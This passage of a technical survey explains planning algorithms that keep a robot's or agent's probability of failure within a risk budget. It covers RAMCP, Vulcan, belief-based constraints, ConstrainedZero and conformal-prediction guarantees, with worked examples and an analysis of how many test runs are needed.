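The "up to 200%" improvement that the paper claims is a doubling of traffic, from 83 vehicles to 166 in the best case. Most of the gain from raising the risk budget was reached at 1%. Planning further ahead reduced traffic in these tests. Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues attribute this to the same budget being spread over more steps in a longer plan.

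The controller also renews the budget with every plan, so the budget doesn't limit the total risk over an hour or a day. If each plan's full 0.01% risk fell in the second before the next plan replaced it, the probability of at least one collision would reach 30% within an hour. The actual risk may be much lower, but the paper's tables report traffic and planning times, not collisions.

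## How do sampling-based planners handle larger problems, and what do they guarantee?

When the tree of possible futures is too large to search in full, a planner can sample part of it. Most planners of this kind use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many runs and grows a tree of the more promising ones. Silver and Veness brought MCTS to POMDPs in 2010 with an algorithm called POMCP. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn at random from the current belief. At every belief already in the tree, POMCP takes the action with the highest value of

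average reward so far + K × √(ln N / Nₐ)

Here N is the number of earlier visits to the belief, Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and K sets how much the search explores. Suppose K is 5. The search has tried action A 80 times, with an average reward of 6, and action B 20 times, with an average reward of 5. Their scores are 7.2 and 7.4, so the next simulation takes B, whose first 20 results may have been unlucky. When a simulation leaves the tree, POMCP adds one new belief, completes the run with random actions and updates the averages on the way back to the start.

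### Rare failures in a search tree

A few dozen simulations are usually enough for a fair estimate of a plan's average reward, but far too few to estimate the probability of a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that a fixed plan fails in less than 0.1% of runs, a planner needs about 3,000 simulations of it without a failure. A tree search can rarely run that many simulations of one plan. With 5 actions and 4 observations per step, there are 160,000 branches after four steps, so 100,000 simulations spread evenly would visit each branch less than once on average. In practice the search concentrates on branches that have given high rewards so far, which favours branches whose failures it hasn't sampled yet.

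A planner can include a risk budget by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every failed simulation and adjusting λ as the search goes on. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* does this for limits on expected cost, which can express a joint risk budget if only the first failure has a cost. However, as *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* points out, such methods meet the limit only once the search has converged, and a large penalty slows convergence. For a plan that fails 0.1% of the time, a penalty of λ = 1,000 lowers the average reward by only 1 but has a standard deviation of about 32 across simulations. The planner would need about 100,000 simulations of that plan to reduce the typical error to 0.1.

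### RAMCP: counting the runs that succeed

RAMCP, the 2018 algorithm from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, counts successes instead of failures. Its upper bound on the risk falls only when a simulation finds a way to succeed, so failures the search never samples can't make a plan look safer than it is.

RAMCP constrains payoff rather than unsafe states. A run's total payoff must reach a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − α. This is equivalent to a joint risk budget of α if every safe run has a total payoff of at least τ and every failed run has a lower one. The rover at the outcrop happens to meet this condition with τ = 3. Its safe runs total 10, 9, 4 or 3, depending on the route and whether it used the camera, while runs that hit the sand total 0 or −1.

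If the rover could cross the sand and still collect the full reward, no payoff threshold τ would separate safe runs from failed ones. The designer could subtract a large penalty from failed runs, but this would also change the average payoff that RAMCP maximises. A simpler fix would be to change the algorithm's test of success from "the payoff reached τ" to "the run never entered the unsafe set". Either way, the agent must be able to tell from its observations whether a run has succeeded, because RAMCP assumes that rewards are observable. For hidden rewards, Chatterjee and colleagues suggest keeping a belief over the payoff so far, which takes more computation. If the agent can fail without noticing, the planner would similarly need to track the probability that each history is still safe.

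At each step of the real run, RAMCP does the following:

1. Simulate runs with POMCP until a time limit.
2. Whenever a simulated run reaches the threshold, copy its whole history of actions and observations into a second tree, called the explicit tree, and calculate the exact beliefs and observation probabilities along it.
3. Work back from the end of that history to the start, updating an upper bound U on the lowest risk the agent can achieve from each point.
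4. Solve a linear program on the explicit tree for the policy with the highest expected payoff whose risk is at most α.
5. Take the first action of that policy, receive an observation, discard the branches that didn't occur and start again.

The bound for taking action a after history h is

U(h, a) = 1 − Σₒ Pr(o | h, a) × (1 − U(h, a, o))

U is 0 at the end of a successful history and 1 for any observation that has no successful history yet. At each point, RAMCP keeps the lowest U among the available actions. For the rover's option of using the camera first, the bound falls like this:

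| Successful runs found so far | Upper bound on the risk of looking first |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| "Firm", then the short route | 1 − 0.69 × 0.913 = 0.37 |
| The same, and "loose", then the detour | 1 − 0.69 × 0.913 − 0.31 = 0.06 |

Once the tree also contains successful runs for driving straight, the linear program can mix the two plans. With a budget of 0.10, the rover drives straight with probability 1/6 and looks first otherwise, the same lottery the bisection method found. The solution includes a risk budget for each possible observation, which RAMCP uses in the next round. If the rover looks first, its new budget is 0.087 after a report of "firm" and 0 after "loose". RAMCP therefore avoids the error of renewing the original budget at every step.

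### What RAMCP guarantees and what it achieved

RAMCP has one guarantee that holds whenever the search stops and another that holds in the limit. If u is the upper bound at the root of the tree after the first search, the probability of a low payoff over the rest of the run is at most u or the budget α, whichever is larger. Suppose the budget is 0.10 and the search ends with u = 0.25. The operator knows before the agent moves that the planner can guarantee 0.25 but not 0.10. In this case, RAMCP takes the action with the lowest bound and minimises risk from then on.

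This early guarantee doesn't cover the payoff. Where the explicit tree ends before the horizon, the linear program uses average payoffs from simulation, which may be wrong. The expected payoff converges to the best that any policy can achieve within the budget only as the search time grows without limit.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on versions of Hallway, a standard problem in which a robot moves through a maze without knowing exactly where it is or which way it faces. The robot can sense only the walls next to it. Some cells contain tasks that may bring a reward or a penalty, and others contain traps that may spin the robot round. The largest version had 67,584 states, 43 observations and a horizon of 30 steps. RAMCP had 5 seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one.

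A tighter budget generally lowered the average payoff, as expected. There were exceptions because the search had too little time to converge on the larger problems. The paper also says that RAMCP's stated risk was roughly a lower bound on the observed share of low payoffs. By the paper's own theorem, it should be an upper bound, so this is probably a mistake.

Randomising made a large difference in these tests:

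| Hallway version | Budget for a low payoff | Average payoff, deterministic | Average payoff, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,584 states | 0.41 | 645 | 1,167 |
| 7,680 states | 0.30 | 107 | 696 |

Ono and colleagues had found only marginal gains from randomising in most of their path-planning problems. The short search may partly explain the gap here, since a deterministic policy has fewer ways to fit the budget when the explicit tree contains only a few successful histories.

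These budgets are also far larger than a rover's operators would accept, and RAMCP is likely to struggle with small ones. To prove that the risk is at most 1%, the explicit tree must contain successful histories that together cover 99% of the probability. If each step has two equally likely observations, a ten-step plan has 1,024 possible histories, and the search must find at least 1,014 of them. For a 20-step plan, it must find more than a million. Each addition to the tree requires exact belief updates, which Chatterjee and colleagues describe as the main obstacle to a faster search. They suggest replacing the exact beliefs with particles, but this would weaken the guarantee.

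### How Vulcan checks one history at a time

*Vulcan*, a 2018 algorithm by Ayton and Williams, replaces the shared budget, which links branches, with a stricter test that the planner can apply to each history separately. It assumes that the agent can see the state and that the first failure ends the run.

Take a history in which the agent stayed safe, and let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the probabilities of failure it faced at each step. The paper defines the sequence execution risk of this history as

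ser = 1 / [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)] − 1

For a history that contains a failure, ser is 0. The average of ser over the histories a policy can produce equals the policy's execution risk. If ser is at most Δ for every such history, the average is also at most Δ, so the policy meets the joint bound.

The example of the robot that passes a fire, with a risk of 0.1 at each of two points, shows why this works. Its only safe history has a probability of 0.81 and ser = 1/0.81 − 1 = 0.235. The average over all histories is therefore 0.81 × 0.235 = 0.19, which is the execution risk calculated earlier. The formula gives safe histories a higher value because the failed ones contribute nothing to the average.

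The planner can now search as if there were no shared budget. When a simulated history reaches the horizon, Vulcan calculates its ser. If this is above the limit, Vulcan deletes the last action and tries another. If no other action is left to try, it deletes the preceding action. In the earlier five-step example, Vulcan would check at most 3.2 million histories, instead of a 239-digit number of policies.

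### The price of a local test

The local test rejects some policies that meet the budget. With Δ = 0.2, the route past the fire has a true risk of 0.19 but a ser of 0.235, so Vulcan would reject it. For a fixed budget, the designer can correct this by raising Vulcan's limit to Δ/(1 − Δ), which is 0.25 here. The true risk still can't exceed Δ, because only the safe histories contribute to the average and their total probability is less than 1. The correction hardly matters for small budgets, since it raises a limit of 1% to only 1.01%.

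A larger loss comes from forbidding trade-offs between branches. In the earlier example with two equally likely observations, the best deterministic plan under a budget of 0.10 took the bold action after "left" and the careful action after "right", for an average reward of 7. The bold action has a risk of 0.2, so its history fails Vulcan's test with or without the correction. Vulcan would choose the careful action in both branches, for an average reward of 4.

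The benefit of this strictness is that the remaining risk never exceeds the fixed limit at any state the agent reaches safely, because removing the steps already taken from a history can only lower its ser. Vulcan therefore rules out the plans that Ho and colleagues call stochastic self-destruction. Like their recursive limit, it would also forbid the flight with the engine warning light under a budget of 1%.

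Vulcan also lets the budget depend on the expected reward. For example, Δ(x) = 0.002x allows a risk of 0.4% for a plan with an expected reward of 2 and 0.8% for a plan with an expected reward of 4. The function must never decrease and must be concave, meaning that each extra unit of reward raises the allowed risk by no more than the one before. Ayton and Williams recommend setting each history's limit from the average reward of its actions, not the reward actually received, so that one unlucky low reward doesn't rule out an otherwise good action.

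### How fast is it?

Most of the tests in *Vulcan* use a gambling game with three machines. The player doesn't know how often each machine pays out and has to learn this by playing. Each play also has a 0.05% to 0.15% chance of breaking the machine, which ends the game. The player can stop at any time and collect a small safe reward for every remaining play.

| Plays | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
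| 2 to 8 | Vulcan's test applied to every history, against the best deterministic policy | 0% to 3.3% less reward |
| 6 | The same exhaustive search, against an integer program | 600 times faster |
| 9 | Vulcan for 60 seconds, against the exhaustive search for 18 minutes | same policy in 90% of runs |
| 10 | Vulcan for 310 seconds, against RAO* for 3,516 seconds | 1.2% less reward |

The integer program treated every history as a separate state. Merging identical states and allowing random choices turns it into a much easier linear program, but the exhaustive search was still more than 50 times faster than this linear program.

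The result against RAO* depends on the size of the game. RAO* was about twice as fast in games of up to seven plays. Its speed also depends on its estimates, and its estimate of future reward, 0.7 per play, was loose. The best policies in a similar version of the game earned about 0.53 per play. A tighter estimate would probably have narrowed the gap.

In the paper's largest problem, a vehicle collects samples while steering between obstacles. It chooses among eight directions nine times, and each sample has four possible results, which gives about 3.5 × 10¹³ histories. Vulcan found a policy in three minutes. When the risk budget grew with reward, the vehicle entered a narrow gap between two obstacles only when its samples indicated enough reward. The paper doesn't compare the policy's reward with the optimal reward, which would be hard to compute for a problem this large.

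In this problem and in the gambling game, part of the world is hidden, so the planner treats what the agent has learned so far as part of the state. The same approach would work for other POMDPs with a manageable number of observations, as long as the agent always notices a failure.

If the user stops Vulcan early, the bound covers only the part of the policy that the search has explored, as if each run ended there. A final clean-up checks the next outcome of every chosen action, but not what follows it. Vulcan therefore counts unexplored futures as safe, while RAMCP counts them as failures. In the ten-play game, longer searches tended to lower the expected reward because Vulcan kept finding histories that broke the limit. Every run of at least 310 seconds produced a complete policy, to which the full bound applies. A complete policy for the sampling vehicle needs 87,381 decisions. The search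 might be able to complete one in three minutes, but Ayton and Williams don't report whether it did.

### Limiting the risk of beliefs instead of runs

Neither RAMCP nor Vulcan can work directly with a sensor that returns continuous measurements, because both rely on a finite list of observations. Zhitnikov and Indelman designed their planners for such sensors. With θ as the limit on a belief's immediate risk f(b), the condition they propose is

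Pr( f(b₁) ≤ θ and f(b₂) ≤ θ and … and f(bₕ) ≤ θ ) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability here is over the observations the agent may receive, so ε is the share of observation sequences that may contain a belief over the limit. Two cases show how different this is from a joint risk budget, with θ = 5% and ε = 0:

| Case | Meets the condition on beliefs? | Probability of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, each with an independent 5% risk that no observation reduces | yes | 64% |
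| The flight whose warning light comes on once in 1,000 flights, after which the risk is 20% | no | 0.02% |

By the union bound, this condition still limits the probability of ever failing to at most ε + hθ, where h is the number of steps. For a joint budget of 1% over 20 steps with ε = 0, each belief may have an immediate risk of at most 0.05%. The planner would need at least 2,000 equally weighted particles just to represent a risk that small.

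The condition's main advantage is that the planner can often stop checking a plan early. If it is set to sample 100 observation sequences and allows ε = 0.1, it can accept the plan after 90 sequences pass or reject it after 11 fail. With ε = 0, it can reject the plan after one failure. The result is exact only for the sampled sequences. Even if all 100 pass, up to 3% of the remaining possible sequences could break the limit at the usual 95% confidence level.

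### Collisions and planning times

In the 2023 experiments, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. It planned one or two steps ahead and replanned 21 times per run. The table compares the condition on beliefs, with ε = 0, to a chance constraint with the same required probability of safety. When planning two steps ahead, the chance-constrained planner uses the faster approximation, which evaluates the reward as if the robot had never failed.

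| Steps planned ahead | Required safety | Condition on beliefs: runs with a collision | Chance constraint: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 7 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 5 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 12 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

The chance constraint did very badly in the one-step results, but this doesn't show that joint bounds are unsafe, because the planner renewed its full budget each time it replanned. Twenty-one plans that are each 90% safe could add up to a failure probability of 89%, so 19 collisions in 50 runs are well within what the designer permitted. The condition on beliefs doesn't bound the whole run either. Checking every sampled belief instead of the average made it more cautious with one-step planning, but also kept the robot further from the goal. With two-step planning, the difference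 in collisions nearly disappeared.

For two steps and a required safety of 0.9, the cumulative planning times were:

| Planner | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Condition on beliefs | 360 |
| Chance constraint, faster approximation | 445 |
| Chance constraint, importance sampling | 1,899 |

The condition on beliefs cut planning time by 81% compared with importance sampling but by only 19% compared with the approximation, so most of the saving came from avoiding importance sampling rather than from changing the constraint.

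### A tree that contains only safe actions

The 2023 planner expands a fixed number of observations after every action, so its computation grows quickly with each extra step. The 2024 follow-up uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead and also allows continuous actions. It sets ε = 0, so it deletes an action as soon as any belief sampled after that action breaks the limit.

When the planner deletes a dangerous action, it must also correct the values that action affected, because MCTS computes a belief's value by averaging over all the actions it has tried there. Suppose the search has tried a safe action 60 times, with an average reward of 4, and a dangerous one 40 times, with an average of 10. The belief's value is then 6.4. If the planner deletes the dangerous action but keeps this value, earlier actions that lead to the belief will still look better than they are. The 2024 algorithm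 subtracts the deleted action's contribution from every value on the path back to the start, which here lowers the belief's value to 4.

The planner also checks the belief before each observation arrives. This belief averages over every possible observation, including those the search hasn't sampled. Suppose an action leads to a belief with a 1% risk nine times in ten and to one with a 50% risk otherwise. If the search has sampled only the common observation, the action looks acceptable under a 5% limit. But the risk before the observation is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, so the planner deletes the action. This check can still miss a dangerous belief if its observation is rare enough.

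So whenever the search stops, every action in the tree meets the condition for the observations sampled so far. The 2024 paper reports that even after very few simulations, the planner chose a much safer action than a baseline did. It also proves that a modified version converges in probability to the best value under the constraint at an exponential rate, so the chance of a sizeable error shrinks towards zero as the search continues.

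The analysis requires the robot's movements to have a limited range, because with unlimited noise a long enough search would eventually find an unsafe belief after every action and so delete every action. It also does not account for the particle filter's random errors, which matter most when the permitted risk is small.

### Guarantees at any stopping time and in the limit

The table compares these planners with the exact methods from earlier sections. All the guarantees assume a correct model. "Joint risk" means the execution risk at the start.

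| Method | Hidden state? | What it bounds | If stopped early | If it finishes, or in the limit | Largest problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming with a flag (Schmid and colleagues, 2023) | no | joint risk | a policy within the budget, with a known limit on the lost reward | best policy, apart from grid error | grid of 50 × 50 positions |
| Integer program (Alyassi and Khonji, 2021) | no | joint risk | any complete solution found so far meets the budget | best deterministic policy | 49,526 states, counted per step |
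| RAO* (2016) | yes | joint risk | none, since the reported risk may be too low | best deterministic policy | ten-play gambling game, in the tests of *Vulcan* |
| RAMCP (2018) | yes | probability of a low payoff | a valid upper bound on the risk, which may exceed the budget | best randomised policy | 67,584 states, 30 steps |
| Vulcan (2018) | no | joint risk | covers only the explored part of the policy | within the budget, but with some loss of reward | 3.5 × 10¹³ histories |
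| Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) | yes | immediate risk of each belief | none stated | exact only for the sampled observations | continuous, two steps ahead |
| 2024 follow-up | yes | immediate risk of each belief | holds for the observations sampled so far | converges to the best value under the constraint | continuous states, actions and observations |
| ConstrainedZero (2024) | yes | joint risk, combined as if steps were independent | depends on a learned risk estimate | depends on a learned risk estimate | aircraft collision avoidance and CO₂ storage |

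## How far can the bound be trusted when the risk estimate or the model is learned?

A planner can learn to predict execution risk from experience, which makes larger problems feasible but removes the proof that the policy stays within its budget. ConstrainedZero (Moss et al., 2024) works this way. It extends BetaZero, a 2023 planner for POMDPs based on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

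### What the network learns

ConstrainedZero's neural network receives a short summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation. It predicts the expected reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of a failure between now and the horizon. Training repeats two steps:

1. Simulate many runs, choosing each action by Monte Carlo tree search with the current network. For every belief along a run, record which actions the search preferred, how much reward followed, and whether the run failed at that step or later.
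2. Retrain the network to predict these records from the belief summaries.

The network therefore learns the risk of acting as the planner acted during training. It has few failures to learn from, since 1,000 runs with a risk of 1% contain only about ten, and a safer policy produces even fewer. Because the summary keeps only a belief's mean and variance, the network predicts the same risk for any two beliefs that share them, even if one is far more dangerous, as with the rover that might have confused two landmarks.

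When a simulation leaves the search tree, the network's prediction replaces the rest of the run. The planner then works back towards the start, combining the immediate risk p with the later risk p′:

p + (1 − p) × p′

Moss and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. As the corridor example showed, the formula is right only if p′ comes from the safe belief. The planner can also multiply the second term by a weight below 1, which makes distant failures count for less and can bring the estimate below the true risk.

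The search then averages these figures over all its simulations, including those in which it was only exploring. Suppose that after an action it tries a safe continuation in 90 simulations and a continuation with a risk of 0.5 in another 10. It estimates the action's risk as 0.05, even if the agent would always choose the safe continuation.

### A threshold that can rise above the budget

At each belief, the search considers only actions whose estimated risk F(b, a) is at or below a threshold. If the threshold were always the stated budget, Δ₀, there might be no such action. ConstrainedZero therefore adjusts the threshold after every new risk estimate, using a simplified form of adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method from 2021:

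Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η × (err − Δ₀)

Here err is 1 if the estimate was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. The planner then moves Δ(b) into the range between the lowest and highest estimated risks among the actions it has tried. Finally, it uses the larger of Δ₀ and Δ(b) as the threshold.

This threshold is never stricter than the stated budget, but it can be much looser. If the safest action tried so far has an estimated risk of 0.2, the threshold immediately rises to at least 0.2, even with a budget of 0.01. The planner therefore always has an action to choose, but the budget is no longer a hard limit.

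The step size η also affects how much the threshold moves. With a budget of 0.01 and η = 0.1, one estimate above the threshold can raise the threshold from 0.01 to 0.109, and undoing that increase takes 99 estimates below the threshold. In tests on one benchmark, larger steps led to more reward and more risk. Moss and colleagues chose η = 0.00001. With that value, one estimate above the threshold raises it by less than 0.00001.

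The paper cites a proof that the adaptive method converges to its target. But the update controls how often an estimated risk exceeds the threshold (err = 1), which isn't the same as how often the agent fails, and the estimates may be wrong. The paper also warns that adapting the threshold while planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target.

### Results on three benchmarks

In LightDark, a robot moves along a line and has to stop within one unit of the origin, but it can locate itself accurately only near a light ten units away. In the aircraft task, it climbs or descends to avoid another aircraft with as few alerts and reversals as possible. In the third task, the agent injects CO₂ underground, and any leak is a failure. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed, followed by the average reward:

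| Planner | LightDark, budget 0.01 | Aircraft, budget 0.01 | CO₂ storage, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold, no adaptation | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Network's preferred action, no search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |
| Action with the lowest learned risk | 0.80; 0.05 | 0.00; −1.62 | 0.00; 0.00 |

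The fixed threshold led to many more failures than the adaptive one, even though it is never looser. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fixed constraint ignoring the outcomes of the planner's actions. Another likely reason is that the planner gives every action above the threshold a score of zero, so if all actions are above it, the scores don't distinguish the safest one. In that case, the adaptive threshold rises to the risk level of the safest action. The experiment removes both this jump and the gradual update, so it doesn't show which matters more.

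The planner in the last row looks one step ahead and picks the action with the lowest predicted risk, yet it failed in 80% of LightDark runs. The network had learned the risk of acting like the full planner, so its predictions may be poor for an agent that behaves differently.

LightDark and the aircraft task also can't test the independence assumption. The robot can fail only when it stops, and the aircraft only when they meet, so the immediate risk is zero until the final step and the formula reduces to p′. For the same reason, the planner can renew its full budget at every step of these tasks without penalty. A rover that risks getting stuck throughout its journey would be a harder test.

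Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero on LightDark, using failure penalties between 10 and 1,000 for BetaZero. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of these penalties, and its failure rate and reward varied less. BetaZero also performed well with a suitable penalty, but the designer had to try several to find one. ConstrainedZero also needed some tuning, since its step size came from a similar search on the same benchmark.

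### What can 100 runs show?

The failure rates in the top row match the budgets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm that the true rates do. Standard binomial limits give:

| Failures in 100 runs | 95% upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10.2% |

The aircraft result is therefore compatible with a failure rate almost three times the budget. The usual formula for standard error gives zero whenever a sample contains no failures, so the reported 0.00 doesn't mean the result is certain.

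To support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, a test without failures needs enough runs n that a policy with a 1% risk would rarely pass:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 299. If the designer decides in advance to allow one failure, the test needs 473 runs.

A policy that is within the limit can easily fail this test. One with a true risk of 0.5% gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a true risk of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. If the planner uses nearly all of its budget, say 0.9% out of 1%, it takes roughly 25,000 runs to have an even chance of showing that the policy is within the limit. A designer who can do only a few hundred runs should therefore plan with a budget well below the real limit and accept the loss of reward.

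Repeating the test weakens it. Suppose the designer retrains the network after every failed test, and each new policy has a true risk of exactly 1%. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes in 14 attempts is 51%.

The test treats the policy as a black box, so it works for hidden states and for any kind of risk estimate, as long as the runs are independent and the policy doesn't change between them. It also covers errors in the model, but only if the runs take place on the real system, and few operators can afford to send 299 rovers.

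### Search, estimate or model?

A policy with a learned risk estimate can go wrong for three separate reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Source of error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The planner never tries using the camera, or never samples the observation that leads to a cliff | Search for longer and see whether the plan changes |
| Risk estimate | The network predicts a risk of 0.5% where 2% of simulated runs fail | Compare predictions with many new simulated runs |
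| Model | Loose sand is more common than the simulator assumes | Collect data from the real system |

If it finishes, RAO* removes the first two errors but not the third. ConstrainedZero's benchmark results come from the same simulated problems it trained on, so they don't measure the third error.

Small model errors matter because a joint bound accumulates them. Suppose a model shows a route as perfectly safe, but the real probability of failure is 0.01% at each step, independently of earlier steps. The total risk that the planner misses is 1 − 0.9999ʰ:

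| Steps, h | Risk the model misses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

An error of 0.01% per step uses up a 1% budget in 100 steps. Measuring single steps instead of whole runs doesn't make the error much easier to detect, because ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% per step with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 steps without a failure, as much driving as 300 runs of 100 steps.

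### Guarantees when the dynamics are unknown

Three methods offer guarantees for systems with unknown dynamics. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn a model and check how far the real system strays from it. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) keep an approximate model and add a safety margin around every obstacle. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) plan for the worst model that fits the data.

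| Method | What the probability is taken over | Data needed | Hidden states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The starting state, the run that follows, and the sampled data | 1,000 runs for calibration and 2,000 for verification, besides those for training | no |
| Natraj and colleagues | A new planning problem and the calibration data | 100 planning problems, with 10 control sequences tried on each | no |
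| Lu and Yi | The run, for the limit on violations; the sampled data, for the confidence in that limit | Many samples of the next state for every pair of state and action | no |

The first two use conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a margin for the next one. Suppose a designer measures a model's error on 100 independent cases. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is at most the 91st smallest of the 100 with a probability of at least 90%, however the errors are distributed. But the 90% is an average over possible sets of 100 calibration cases as well as over new cases, so the margin from an unlucky set may hold less than 90% of the time.

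**Conformal reachability.** Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next state and chain its predictions together to forecast a whole run. They then use conformal prediction to find a margin for each step, such that a real run stays within all of the margins with a probability of at least 1 − α. A starting state passes if its predicted path, widened by these margins, never touches the unsafe set. If a share v of N sampled starting states passes, the paper's lower bound on the probability of staying safe throughout is

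(v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where δ allows for bad luck in the sample. The experiments use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.829, so the method can't certify a risk below 17% with these settings. To certify 1% with α = 0.005 and δ = 0.002, it would need about 376,000 starting states. Most of this comes from a cautious formula for the sampling error. The exact binomial limit behind the 299-run test would need only about 2,050, if all of them passed.

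The proof assumes that the margins hold with probability at least 1 − α from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The runs that leave the margins could all begin from a few starting states that pass the check. A union bound fixes this, because a run can become unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or the run leaves the margins. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α lowers the best possible bound only slightly, from 0.829 to 0.826.

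The certified horizons are short. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the policies from Ma and colleagues had useful guarantees for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), compared with 20 steps (1 second) for the other methods. Two of the other methods matched the guarantees on simulated drones, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place.

**Conformal constraint tightening.** Natraj and colleagues start with an approximate model, such as a car model that ignores friction. For each calibration problem, they find several control sequences that would work according to the model, run them on the real system and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They use conformal prediction to turn these distances into a single margin. The planner enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that margin, then plans as if the model were exact. The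 guarantee covers the whole run, including reaching the goal.

Natraj and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not apply to each task individually. Suppose 10% of a delivery company's routes are icy and the rest are dry. A 90% guarantee could still hold if the robot failed on every icy route, even when the operator can see the ice before the robot sets out.

Two further gaps limit how literally the stated probability can be taken. The margin should cover the worst of all control sequences feasible under the model, but the experiments test only ten per problem, and the planner may later choose one that strays further than those ten. The guarantee also averages over all problems, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner finds plans for only half of the problems, a 10% failure level allows up to 20% of those plans to fail.

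In the experiments, the method did better than its guarantee. With a simulated drone, random disturbances and a learned model, the share of returned plans that succeeded rose from about 80% at a required level of 30% to 100% at a required level of 90%. Planning without the margin succeeded in about 55% of cases. The tests didn't go above a required level of 90%. With 100 calibration problems, the highest possible level is about 99%, and reaching it requires using the largest error in the set. A level of 99.9% would need at least 999 problems.

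Lu and Yi learn a bound on the risk from sampled data, assuming a finite number of states that are all visible. For each action in each state, they build a set of plausible probabilities for what happens next. They then calculate the risk backwards from the horizon, using the plausible probabilities that give the highest risk at every step. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result can't be lower than the true risk.

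Because the sets don't depend on the policy, they remain valid when the planner chooses its policy after seeing the data. This avoids the problem of testing one policy after another until one passes by luck. The paper also describes a method that learns a policy without a model, tests it on new runs, and returns "unresolved" if there isn't enough evidence.

The certificate needs a lot of data. The number of samples required for each state-action pair grows in proportion to 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin below the permitted risk. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives a million samples per pair, before constants and logarithmic factors. Lu and Yi prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Fewer samples may be enough in practice. In a test with a battery on a small power grid and a permitted risk of 15%, 5,000 samples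 per pair were enough to select the best policy in all 60 trials. That policy earned only 0.2% more than the best one under an expected-cost constraint.

The certificate also differs slightly from a joint risk budget, because it limits the probability that a run's discounted total cost exceeds an allowance. An allowance of zero would express "never enter an unsafe state", but the method rounds allowances down in a way that makes zero count as exceeded from the start. A small positive allowance can replace it. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a discount factor of 0.99, a single visit within 100 steps adds at least 0.37 to the total, which would exceed an allowance of 0.3.

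### How wrong can the sensor be?

None of these three methods applies to an agent that can't see its state. Such an agent may also have a wrong model of its sensors. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the observation probabilities can be from the model before a finished policy's expected reward falls too much. Allowing a larger error never improves the worst case, so they find the limit by bisection.

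The rover at the outcrop shows how this would work for a risk budget of 0.10. Looking first stays within the budget as long as the camera misses the sand no more than a third of the time. The miss rate in the model is 20%, so the plan tolerates an error of about 13 percentage points. Kraske and colleagues limit the loss of reward, not the risk, but a designer could express risk as lost reward by giving a reward of −1 for the first entry into the unsafe set and 0 for everything else.

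How far the bound can be trusted depends on whether the error can change during a run. In the paper's example, a rover measures the size and texture of sand grains, and can cross only large, smooth grains or small, angular ones. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it has measured the size correctly, mistaking angular for smooth sends it into the sand. If it has already mistaken large for small, the same texture error makes it turn away. A constant texture fault therefore helps in the second case, but a fault that varies with the rover's history can do harm in both. Allowing for varying faults gives a more cautious bound that takes polynomial time to compute, whereas the time for constant faults can grow exponentially.

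This analysis needs no data from the real system, but the designer has to judge whether the actual sensor is within the limit. It also assumes that the transition model is correct and that the sensor never produces a reading that the model gives zero probability. The analysis would not cover a scratched lens that produces a new kind of image.
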